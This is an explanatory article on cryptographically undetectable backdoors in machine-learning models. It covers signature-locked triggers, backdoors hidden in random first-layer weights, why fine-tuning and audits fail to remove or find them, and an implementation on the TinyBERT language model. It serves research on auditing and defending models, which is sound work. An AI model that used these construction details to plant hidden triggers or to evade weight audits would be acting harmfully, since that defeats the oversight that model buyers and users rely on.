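# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what an audit of model weights can prove

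## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs prepared with secret knowledge. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its users expect. The secret is called the backdoor key, and a prepared input, or the change that turns an ordinary input into one, is called a trigger. For years, researchers published ways to plant backdoors, then ways to detect them, then ways to evade those detection methods. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used methods from cryptography to prove that, if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors escape every test that anyone could run in a reasonable time.

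The result matters because most people who use a model did not train it. A company may commission a model from a supplier or download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anybody can publish. It receives a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company can easily check the model's accuracy by running it on examples that the trainer never saw and counting the errors, but behaviour on rare inputs is much harder to check. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has about one chance in 100,000 of revealing the fault.

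Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on past applications and finds few errors. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, gets it approved. Snoogle can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that makes this change. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never contain the change.

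### Honest and backdoored training

The formal definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest trainer runs a procedure, Train, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h that answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). A dishonest trainer has a pair of procedures, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a triggered input x′ such that

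‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x).

The inequality keeps the distance between the two inputs within a fixed bound γ, and the equation requires the classifier's output to flip. Train and Backdoor also take a number n, the security parameter. A larger n means longer keys and larger models. A procedure is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

These two conditions don't require the backdoor to be hidden, so concealment needs a separate definition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude design in which the model checks whether the least significant digits of an input contain a password. The design meets both conditions, but anyone who reads the model's code will find the backdoor and the password.

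A backdoor also differs from the ordinary fragility of classifiers. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) applies a standard inequality to strings of n independent random bits. If a classifier errs on even 1% of the strings, almost every string is within a modest multiple of √n bit flips of an error. For 10,000 bits, that is hundreds of flips. An auditor who showed only that harmful changes exist near most inputs would therefore flag honest models too. Someone with the backdoor key can use far smaller changes and can produce one on demand for any input.

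### The guessing game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full. A referee draws a model from a distribution of clean models and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the referee gives the auditor the clean model, and if it lands tails, the referee runs the attack on the model first. The auditor examines the model and guesses how the coin landed. The auditor may know the full attack procedure and the data distribution, but not the attack's random choices, the trigger or the target class.

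In the black-box version of the game, the auditor submits inputs and reads outputs. In the white-box version, the auditor reads every weight and, in the 2022 definition, the training data as well. White-box undetectability is the stronger property, because anyone who holds the weights can also run the model. The bank's accuracy test is weaker than either kind of audit but still efficient, so a backdoored model that passes all efficient audits must be about as accurate as a clean one.

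The auditor's score is the advantage:

advantage = | Pr[flags a backdoored model] − Pr[flags a clean model] | = | 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1 |

The two expressions are equal because the coin is fair, so the chance of a correct guess is half the rate of flags on backdoored models plus half the rate of passes on clean ones. An auditor who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The absolute value discards the sign because anyone could reverse the verdicts of an auditor who was reliably wrong.

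An auditor who flags 55% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05 and guesses correctly in the game 52.5% of the time. If the same auditor checked a repository of 1,000 checkpoints (saved sets of weights), 10 of which had been tampered with, we would expect 5.5 correct flags and 495 false ones. About 1.1% of the flagged checkpoints would contain a backdoor, compared with 1% of the whole repository, so the owner would learn almost nothing from the audit. Because tampering is rare, even a good auditor's flags are often wrong. An auditor who catches 99% of backdoors and wrongly flags only 1% of clean models has an advantage of 0.98, but in this repository we would still expect 9.9 false flags alongside 9.9 correct ones.

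Theorems describe how the advantage behaves as n grows. A constant advantage stays above some fixed number, such as 0.05, however large n becomes. An advantage of o(1) shrinks towards zero, possibly very slowly. For example, 1/log₂ n is still about 0.1 at n = 1,000. A negligible advantage eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every higher power. Cryptographers write such an advantage as n^(−ω(1)). One example is 2^(−n), which is about 10^(−301) at n = 1,000.

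Goldwasser and colleagues require a detector's advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones to be negligible, whereas Choudhary and colleagues guarantee only that it is o(1). The difference matters when an auditor can examine many models from one supplier, all clean or all backdoored. If the advantage on each model is 1/n, which o(1) allows, roughly n² models are enough to tell which with near certainty, but no feasible number is enough if the advantage is negligible.

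Neither kind of theorem by itself gives a detector's advantage on a network of fixed size, so someone has to calculate or measure it. Choudhary and colleagues measured a mean advantage of 0.12 for three existing detectors against their own attack. Their theorem applies to every efficient detector, but only in the limit of large n and only if the underlying problem is hard.

The discussion so far applies to auditors with limited computing time. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distributions of clean and backdoored weights are so close that even an auditor with unlimited computation can do little better than guess which one a set of weights came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs such a backdoor for a restricted class of networks.

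### Four questions that an audit might answer

The game formalises only the question of whether a model has a backdoor. A buyer worried about tampering may want to know whether anyone changed the weights, what triggers the backdoor, or whether it can be made harmless. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others.

An auditor with an authentic copy of the original checkpoint can tell whether anyone changed the weights by comparing the files. The result proves little about backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights and the original may already have contained a backdoor. In one of the constructions from 2022, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses, so there is no alteration of the weights to find.

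An auditor may also know that a backdoor exists and still be unable to trigger it. The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues adds a routine to the model that checks for a digital signature, and an auditor who opens the weights may well recognise it. Yet without the key, no efficient procedure finds even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones. By contrast, in the construction that tampers with random numbers, the trigger is the same shift for every input, so seeing one input before and after the shift is enough to recover the key.

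A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. If a signature can work only in the last few coordinates of the input, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that a user can overwrite those coordinates with random values before every query. This disables the backdoor if there is one and usually does little harm if there is none. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that backdoors can be mitigated without being detected more generally, provided that the true labels have suitable structure. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, compared the idea to hand sanitizer, which people can use without first finding out whether their hands are dirty.

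### How a proof can cover every possible auditor

Researchers cannot test every auditor that someone might invent, so the proofs work by reduction. They show how to turn any successful auditor into a solver for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

Suppose that honest training begins with a table of random numbers, that a dishonest trainer takes the table from a source with a hidden pattern, and that telling the two sources apart is a hard problem. Then no efficient auditor can tell the finished models apart with an advantage of, say, 0.05. If one could, anyone with a table of unknown origin could run the rest of the training on it, give the resulting model to the auditor and copy the verdict. The model would be exactly what the honest trainer would have produced if the table was random, and exactly what the dishonest trainer would have produced if it had the pattern, so this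 method would tell the sources apart with the same advantage of 0.05. It would also be efficient, because both the training and the audit are efficient, and that contradicts the assumption that the problem is hard.

The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To tell them apart by queries alone, a black-box auditor must submit such an input, which requires forging a signature without the key.

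A reduction applies only within the rules of its security game. The theorem doesn't limit what an auditor can find using information the game excludes, such as a key obtained from one of the supplier's employees or observations of the training.

Three hard problems support most of the constructions.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function, so the 2022 black-box result requires only that one-way functions exist.

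A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector appears to be infeasible in high dimensions, even for quantum computers. The learning-with-errors problem is to recover a secret vector from linear equations with small random errors. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) recount in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that Oded Regev proved an efficient method for solving typical instances of this problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst cases of certain lattice problems.

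In the planted clique problem, a coin flip decides whether each pair of n points in a network is linked, and the task is to tell whether someone has also secretly linked every pair among k of the points, forming a clique. For a million points, exhaustive search could in principle detect a planted clique of a little over 40, but nobody knows an efficient method for cliques much smaller than √n, which here is 1,000.

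The hardness assumptions behind these backdoors are not equally well supported. Almost all of cryptography would fail if one-way functions did not exist. Lattice assumptions are supported by Regev's result, which links the hardness of typical cases to that of worst cases. Planted clique is only conjectured to be hard in typical cases, without a similar link to worst cases.

No one has proved that any of the three problems is hard, and the evidence that they are is that attacks on them have failed. Bogdanov and colleagues cite the long scrutiny that assumptions like theirs received while the United States chose encryption standards to withstand quantum computers. The AI company Anthropic added to the record of failed attacks on 30 November 2026, when it released a quantum algorithm against some lattice problems. The independent researchers consulted for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical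 way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) thought it completely impractical, because it would need a machine with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption faster. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, three companion papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured ones. The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so its proof still holds. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that the US standards institute withdrew HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, from consideration after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found a way to compromise it. A backdoor that relied on HAWK signatures would have lost its guarantee, and its owner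 could not easily replace the scheme in a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Clean compared with what?

The auditor's task in the game is to tell backdoored models from a specific distribution of clean ones, called the clean reference distribution, rather than to decide whether a model is clean in general. A claim of undetectability can therefore be true for one reference distribution and false for another.

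Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) compare a backdoored model with whatever the honest training procedure, Train, produces. They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", a broader claim than their theorems support. Their black-box theorem holds for every training procedure, but their white-box theorems cover only two ways of training networks with one hidden layer. In both, the honest procedure draws the first layer of weights at random, so the trainer can hide a pattern in those weights.

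Kalavasis and colleagues cover networks of any depth by changing what the backdoored model is compared with. They assume that honest firms obfuscate their models before release, rewriting them so that the code is unintelligible but the behaviour stays the same. A backdoored model then looks like every other obfuscated model. An auditor could easily pick it out from ordinary checkpoints, but only by recognising the obfuscation. The 2022 paper does not count an earlier obfuscated construction as "undetectable" for this reason, since natural training does not produce such models. How much the later theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether honest suppliers obfuscate, because if they do not, a buyer can refuse obfuscated models.

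Pretrained models raise a further difficulty, because a supplier usually publishes one checkpoint with no obvious distribution behind it. Choudhary and colleagues create a distribution by adding a little random noise to the weights of a benign checkpoint. They prove that the noisy copies give the same answers as the original on every input, provided the original classifies its inputs decisively enough. They argue that, because a backdoor is a property of a model's behaviour, any sound detector must pass all the noisy copies and therefore distinguish them from the backdoored models, which they prove is hard.

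The argument is valid for detectors that must never reject a harmless model, but a repository can accept some wrongful rejections. If it could recognise the added noise, it could reject every checkpoint that contained it, backdoored or not. This would exclude some harmless models, but few honest suppliers would have reason to publish them.

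## A backdoor locked by a digital signature

The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to confirm that a software update came from its publisher. A signature scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Signing uses the secret key to compute a signature for a message. Verification uses the public key to check whether a signature is valid for a message, so anyone can do it, but only the holder of the secret key can sign.

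RSA, one of the oldest schemes, works with remainders. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the signing key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check this signature by computing 16³ = 4,096 and confirming that the remainder after dividing by 33 is 4, the original message. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows an efficient way to work out the signing key without that number's prime factors (3 and 11 in this example).

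Signatures in this bare version are easy to forge, even with long keys. A forger can pick 2 as the signature and cube it to get 8, a message for which 2 is a valid signature. Practical schemes prevent this by signing a scrambled digest of the message, called a hash.

Suppose a forger has the verification key and can ask the owner to sign any messages, as many as time allows. The forger succeeds by producing any valid pair of message and signature that the owner did not supply, including a new signature for a message the owner has already signed. A signature scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

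### A simpler lock without cryptography

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that uses a checksum, a simple arithmetic test, instead of a signature. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. For each group, the model records a 1 if the number of non-negative coordinates is odd and a 0 if it is even. If the resulting bits match the secret string, the model outputs the sign of one designated coordinate instead of its classifier's result.

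For example, an input with six coordinates has three pairs, and the secret string might be 1, 0, 1. The input (4, −2, 1, 3, −5, −6) has one non-negative number in the first pair, two in the second and none in the third, so the parities are 1, 0, 0. Changing −5 to 5 gives 1, 0, 1, which passes the test. With an n-bit secret string, the key holder flips at most n + 1 signs, including the one that sets the output, and never changes the size of a number. A randomly chosen string matches any given input with probability 2^(−n), so with n = 2,048 an accuracy test would almost certainly not reveal the backdoor.

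This design is weak because every input has to match the same string. Anyone who reads the model can find the string, and anyone who knows the grouping can work it out from a single triggered input. Signatures remove this weakness because the model contains only the public key, and each message needs its own signature.

### The signature construction and its proof

In the signature version, the backdoored model g reads every input as three parts, (w, y, σ). Most of the content is in w, y is a single bit, and σ is a block of n bits that may or may not be a signature. If h is the original classifier, then

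g(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a loan approved, the key's holder sets y = 0, signs (w, 0) and replaces σ with the signature. The content in w stays the same, so at most n + 1 bits change.

The signature has to cover y as well as w. Otherwise, anyone who saw a triggered input could change the bit that selects the output, keep the signature and obtain a new triggered input (van Harskamp, 2025, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*).

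Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor of this kind. The backdoor is non-replicable, and it is black-box undetectable when the backdoored model is compared with models the original procedure produces. The attacker doesn't need the training data, because the signature check can be added to a finished model.

The proof uses a successful auditor to build a forger. The forger has the verification key but not the signing key, which is enough to build the backdoored model around any classifier h, let the auditor query it, and check each query for a valid signature. Until a query contains one, the model answers exactly as h would, so the auditor learns nothing about which model is answering. The auditor's advantage is therefore at most the probability that some query contains a valid signature. Any such query gives the forger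 a forgery, so if the scheme is unforgeable, this probability is negligible.

The forger could also hand over the complete model, since it contains no secret. The same argument therefore applies to someone who reads every weight and searches for an input on which g and h differ.

Suppose each test query has a 2^(−128) chance, or about 3 × 10^(−39), of containing a valid signature. An auditor who runs a trillion queries (10^12) then has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−27) of finding a trigger. At a million queries per second, this would take 12 days. The auditor would need about 2 × 10^38 queries for an even chance of finding one.

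For a particular model, the difficulty of finding an input that passes the signature check depends on the best known way to forge signatures in the attacker's chosen scheme, which may be much faster than guessing. Van Harskamp built a version with 1,024-bit RSA signatures and puts the chance that a random input passes at 2^(−1024). But someone who finds the public key in the model can try to factor it, which takes far fewer than 2^1024 steps.

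### What captured triggers reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing two attackers who both have the backdoored model. One can also submit inputs and receive triggered versions of them. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, where the triggered input is not one the attacker received. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggered inputs raises the chance of success only negligibly.

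The definition compares the backdoored classifier with an honestly trained one because even ordinary classifiers may let anyone find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake. If honest training produced a classifier with no adversarial examples, every input to the backdoored version would have one, but nobody without the key could efficiently find any.

To prove the property, Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker without help can simulate it by generating a new key pair, putting the verification key in the model and signing as many triggered examples as needed. Any new pair of inputs found with these examples cannot depend on a new signature, because that would be a forgery. The pair must instead exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier, so it also works on the original model.

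This limits what an investigator can do with captured evidence. Suppose the bank seizes 50 triggered loan applications. Resubmitting them unchanged produces the same approvals, but copying a signature onto another customer's application has no effect, because the signature is valid only for the original content. The investigator therefore cannot demonstrate the backdoor on a new application. If an engineer later claims to have repaired the model, the investigator can test the repair only on the 50 captured applications.

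If the investigator opens the model and finds the verification key, the bank could search its records for every application that carried a valid signature, because anyone can use that key to check signatures. It could also screen new applications this way, but it still could not produce a trigger.

Attackers have used a similar lock in ordinary software. In 2024, a backdoor turned up in xz, a widely used compression library. According to the Linux news site LWN, the backdoor checked whether the attacker's private key had signed an incoming command. A post on the oss-sec mailing list called the backdoor "gated/unreplayable".

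### What the weights reveal

The construction is not designed to hide the signature check from an auditor who inspects the model. Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the check might be a separate piece of code attached to the network.

An attacker could also build the signature check out of artificial neurons, since a neural network can reproduce any logical circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, with a suitable signature scheme, the check needs only a fixed number of layers, however deep the original network is. One version, based on lattices, needs four. It has to test whether certain sums are close to multiples of a number q. It can do this with sin(πz/q), which is zero exactly when z is a multiple of q. With q = 8, for example, it gives 0 for z = 16 and 1 for z = 20. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a circuit would look more like a naturally trained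 network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

Van Harskamp tried two designs on TinyBERT, a small language model that judges whether two sentences have similar meanings. The RSA version is a separate function that a reader of the model can easily spot. The other version performs the hashing and the signature check with operations that resemble those of a neural network. Van Harskamp considers it harder to spot, but offers no proof that an efficient auditor would miss it. Kalavasis and colleagues get a white-box guarantee by obfuscating the whole network. Other researchers have built cryptographic circuits into language models.

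Disguising the check can also slow a model down. On a small batch of sentence pairs, TinyBERT took 0.49 seconds on its own and 3.24 seconds with the disguised check. The hash function alone accounted for 2.22 seconds. The black-box theorem doesn't cover running times, so an auditor might notice the slowdown by timing the model, without seeing any weights. But timing is not a dependable test, since the RSA version caused no measurable slowdown.

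### Why fine-tuning may leave the backdoor in place

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor might hope to erase it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on trusted data. This is usually done by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A weight that has no effect on the loss does not change.

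The weights in the signature check can easily be of this kind. The buyer's data contain no valid signatures, so the check rejects every example. If the check's final unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, slightly changing a weight inside the check doesn't change the model's answers. In that case, fine-tuning adjusts the classifier but not the check. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that most natural versions of their backdoor behave this way.

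They also prove, more generally, that for any network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and whose gradient is zero for every loss. The size of N′ is O(|N|), at most a constant multiple of the size of N. N′ contains three copies of N, each outputting 0 or 1, and a final unit that takes their majority vote.

Because the copies are identical, the votes are always 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1. Changing a weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the majority of 1, 1, 0 is still 1. The final unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5. Since the total is always 0 or 3, a small change to that threshold or to the weight of one vote also has no effect. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so all its entries are zero. Gradient descent therefore never changes N′, on any data.

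This result is less of an obstacle to a careful buyer than it may appear. The proof covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. It doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to the loss that pulls weights towards zero. It also doesn't cover a buyer who replaces the final layer or changes two copies at once. A buyer could also spot the network by running a single ordinary training step, because no weight would move. The threat in the informal argument is more practical, because the classifier still responds to fine-tuning and the buyer sees nothing unusual.

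### Tests on image classifiers and use as a watermark

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra tested such a backdoor in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) by attaching a signature check to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where the eye can't see the change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean model classified 92.26% of test images correctly. The backdoored model scored 92.29% when the hidden data were in the wrong place and 0.80% when they were in the right place. On ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes, a valid signature reduced accuracy from 80.11% to 1.03%.

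The backdoor failed if even one pixel was wrong, so recompressing the images or adding random noise would probably disable it. However, Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a signature backdoor tolerate some noise.

The check was also slow. With Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, extracting the hidden data from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The ratio was lower for larger classifiers. A Dilithium2 signature is 2,420 bytes, too long to fit in a CIFAR-10 image, so the tests on those images used a scheme with 64-byte signatures.

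The image attack seems to lack non-replicability, one of the properties that the theory promises. The attacker signs a text of their choice and the image's correct label, rather than the image itself. Unless the text is specific to each picture, someone who captured one triggered image could copy its hidden data onto another picture and set off the backdoor there without breaking the signature scheme.

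Ngo and colleagues also turn the backdoor into a watermark, a hidden mark that lets owners recognise their model if a competitor offers it as a service. The owner assigns wrong labels to 100 images and gives an auditor the images with valid signatures. The watermarked models returned the assigned labels for all 100 images. Without valid signatures, the CIFAR-10 model returned 14% of the assigned labels and the ImageNet model returned none.

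In a related test, the researchers simulated 100 customers, each with a separate key and set of assigned labels. Each copy of the model matched all of its own customer's labels. On CIFAR-10, a copy matched an average of 10% of another customer's labels, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, and never more than 23%. If a copy leaked, the model's owner could therefore tell whose it was.

Bogdanov and colleagues propose a similar use for their backdoor. The trainer publishes the backdoor vector, and anyone can then confirm with two queries who trained the model. But publishing the vector also gives everyone the backdoor key. With signatures, an owner could keep the key secret and prove control of the model by signing a message that a judge had just chosen.

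Ngo and colleagues prove that their watermark survives any change to the classifier that leaves the signature check in place, but a thief with the model file can look for the check and delete it. The researchers acknowledge that their protections require black-box access, and that the watermark does not survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. A suspicious buyer could also use distillation to remove a backdoor. The new model learns only from the original classifier's answers, so it does not inherit the signature check as long as none of the training inputs carries a valid signature.

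## A backdoor planted only through the random numbers used in training

An auditor who inspects the weights of a model with a signature backdoor may find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this weakness for a family of models whose training uses a large table of random numbers. The dishonest trainer fills the table from a rigged source and does everything else honestly. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient auditor can distinguish the resulting weights from those of an honestly trained model.

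### Random Fourier features

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and uses the sign of the total to choose between two groups. The boundary between the groups is always flat. In 2007, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed a way to get curved boundaries with little computation. The trainer passes the input through many random waves, called random Fourier features, and trains a linear classifier on their outputs.

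For inputs with d coordinates, the trainer draws m weight vectors g₁, …, g_m. Each consists of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The trainer also draws m offsets b₁, …, b_m between 0 and 1. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The quantity ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is the phase of feature i. The cosine repeats each time the phase grows by 1, so adding a whole number to a phase makes no difference.

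This is a neural network with one hidden layer. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ, while the vectors gᵢ stay as the trainer drew them. With enough features, the network approximates a kernel method, an older and more computationally intensive technique that classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. The dishonest trainer hides the key in the first layer, where an auditor expects to find random numbers.

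### Gaussian pancakes

Suppose the backdoor key is the vector (3, 4) and the first layer contains the weight vectors (0.5, 0.5), (−0.3, 0.6) and (1.1, −0.7). None looks unusual, but their inner products with the key are 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, each halfway between two whole numbers. Honestly drawn vectors would give inner products with many different fractional parts.

The rigged source produces vectors that follow the bell curve in every direction except the key's. Along that direction they fall into thin parallel sheets, because their inner products with the key are always very close to a half-integer. Cryptographers call this arrangement "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length γ, neighbouring sheets are 1/γ apart.

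In two dimensions, a plot of enough vectors would show the stripes. They get harder to find as the dimension grows because the auditor has to look along almost exactly the right direction. In 100 dimensions, the construction uses a key of length 20, so the sheets are 0.05 apart. An auditor could guess a direction and plot the vectors along it, but if the guess is off by 3 degrees or more, the ordinary spread in the other directions blurs the sheets into a smooth bell curve. A random guess lands within 3 degrees about once in 10^130 tries. An auditor doesn't have to search at random, though, so the backdoor is secure only if there is no efficient way to search.

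The evidence for this comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE, which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random and unrelated to y, or

z = the fractional part of ⟨y, ω⟩ + e,

where ω is a secret vector and e is a small random error. The task is to tell which. Bruna and colleagues proved that, if ω has length at least 2√d and the errors are not too small, an efficient method would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Collins and colleagues note that later work gave a simpler reduction, directly from ordinary learning with errors, which doesn't need a quantum computer.

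The reduction from CLWE to pancakes keeps only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2 and discards z. The remaining vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors if z was unrelated to y, and pancakes if z came from the secret. Anyone who could tell the two apart could therefore solve CLWE.

### How the key flips every feature

To trigger the backdoor, the key's holder adds the key to the input. This raises the phase of feature i by ⟨gᵢ, key⟩, a whole number plus one half. The whole number has no effect, but the half reverses the feature's sign, because cos(2π(t + 1/2)) = −cos(2πt).

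The table uses the three weight vectors above, with offsets of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The original input is (1, 2), and the triggered input is (4, 6).

| Weight vector | Phase before | Feature before | Phase after | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.1 | 0.81 | 5.6 | −0.81 |
| (−0.3, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0.31 | 2.7 | −0.31 |
| (1.1, −0.7) | 0.4 | −0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

If training sets the final weights to 1, 2 and −1, the total is 2.24 before the trigger and −2.24 after it, so the classifier changes its answer. Any other final weights would also give totals with opposite signs.

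In a real model, the inner products are only close to half-integers. The first feature in the table has a phase of 0.10 after dropping the whole number, and a perfect trigger would move it to 0.60. If the trigger overshoots by 0.01, the phase becomes 0.61 and the feature is −0.77 instead of −0.81. Such errors add up over thousands of features, so an input whose total was already near zero might not flip. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the total is not too close to zero for any valid input. If this holds only for some inputs, the backdoor is still certain to work on those.

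Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also describe a variant of this trick in which the inner products with the secret vector are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers, so adding the vector leaves every feature unchanged. Since the vector can be very long, the trainer can produce two very different inputs that get the same answer from the model.

### What the theorem guarantees

A trigger that changed every coordinate of the input would be conspicuous, so Goldwasser and colleagues confine the pancakes to a small, secret set of coordinates and fill the rest of each weight vector with ordinary random numbers. By their theorem, for any whole number c the attacker chooses, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2d^(1/(2c)).

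For an input with 10,000 coordinates, c = 2 gives a trigger that changes up to 100 coordinates and has length 20. With c = 4, it changes up to 10 coordinates and has length 6.3. Shorter triggers weaken the guarantee of undetectability, because the auditor's problem is only as hard as CLWE with dimension equal to the number of secret coordinates. The theorem allows any fixed c because that number, d^(1/c) for an input with d coordinates, still grows with d. But in a model of fixed size, a secret confined to 10 coordinates may be easy to find.

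The backdoor is white-box undetectable with negligible advantage, even though the auditor sees the random numbers in the first layer. The clean reference distribution consists of the models that the honest algorithm produces from the same data with a truly random first layer. The proof is the earlier reduction for a table of random numbers, with the pancakes as the hidden pattern. It assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector, and the other is to find a full set of short, linearly independent lattice vectors. Both problems accept any answer within a polynomial factor of the best possible.

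### Why tests of variance fail

Many earlier detectors rely on spectral methods, which look for directions in which data vary more or less than expected. Pancakes show almost no such difference. If the sheets are half a unit apart, at ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and so on, and the number of vectors in each follows the bell curve, the variance along the key differs from 1 by less than 10^(−30). The sheets in the actual construction are closer together, so the difference is even smaller.

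Researchers had evidence of this difficulty before they linked CLWE to lattices. They had proved that, for closely related problems, any method that uses only estimated averages of the data, such as the variance, needs more than polynomial effort. These proofs don't depend on a hardness assumption, but they don't cover every algorithm, so the theorem still needs the lattice assumption.

A polynomial number of vectors still contains enough information to locate the sheets. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find them by trying directions on a very fine grid. In this respect the backdoor is weaker than that of Bogdanov and colleagues, which is hidden even from such an auditor.

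### An honest training run with dishonest randomness

Because the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, a client who kept the supplied first layer and repeated the rest of the training would get the same kind of classifier, with the same backdoor.

A supplier who provides only the file of random weight vectors could plant the backdoor, even if the client trains the final weights on its own private data. The trigger reverses every feature, so it also reverses the output of almost any linear classifier built on those features. Retraining the last layer therefore wouldn't remove the backdoor. Redrawing the first layer would, but the client would then have to train the final weights from scratch.

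Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who demands a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the right algorithm on the right data. Such a proof is not enough unless it also covers where the random numbers came from. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an honest party provides the random numbers and the supplier then proves that it trained the model honestly.

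Cryptography has had backdoored random number generators before. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, a generator in a US government standard. Its backdoor came to light after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

### The consequence for certificates of robustness

A certificate of robustness guarantees that no change to an input within some distance, called the radius, will alter a classifier's answer. Researchers developed these certificates to defend against adversarial examples, and a bank might hope they also rule out backdoors.

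Suppose an efficient certifier never issues a false certificate and certifies 90% of honestly trained models at a radius larger than the trigger. It can't certify any backdoored model at that radius, because the trigger flips each model's output on some inputs. The certifier would then distinguish clean models from backdoored ones with an advantage of 0.9, which would contradict undetectability. An efficient certifier that never issues a false certificate must therefore fail to certify nearly all clean models at that radius, even if they are perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness.

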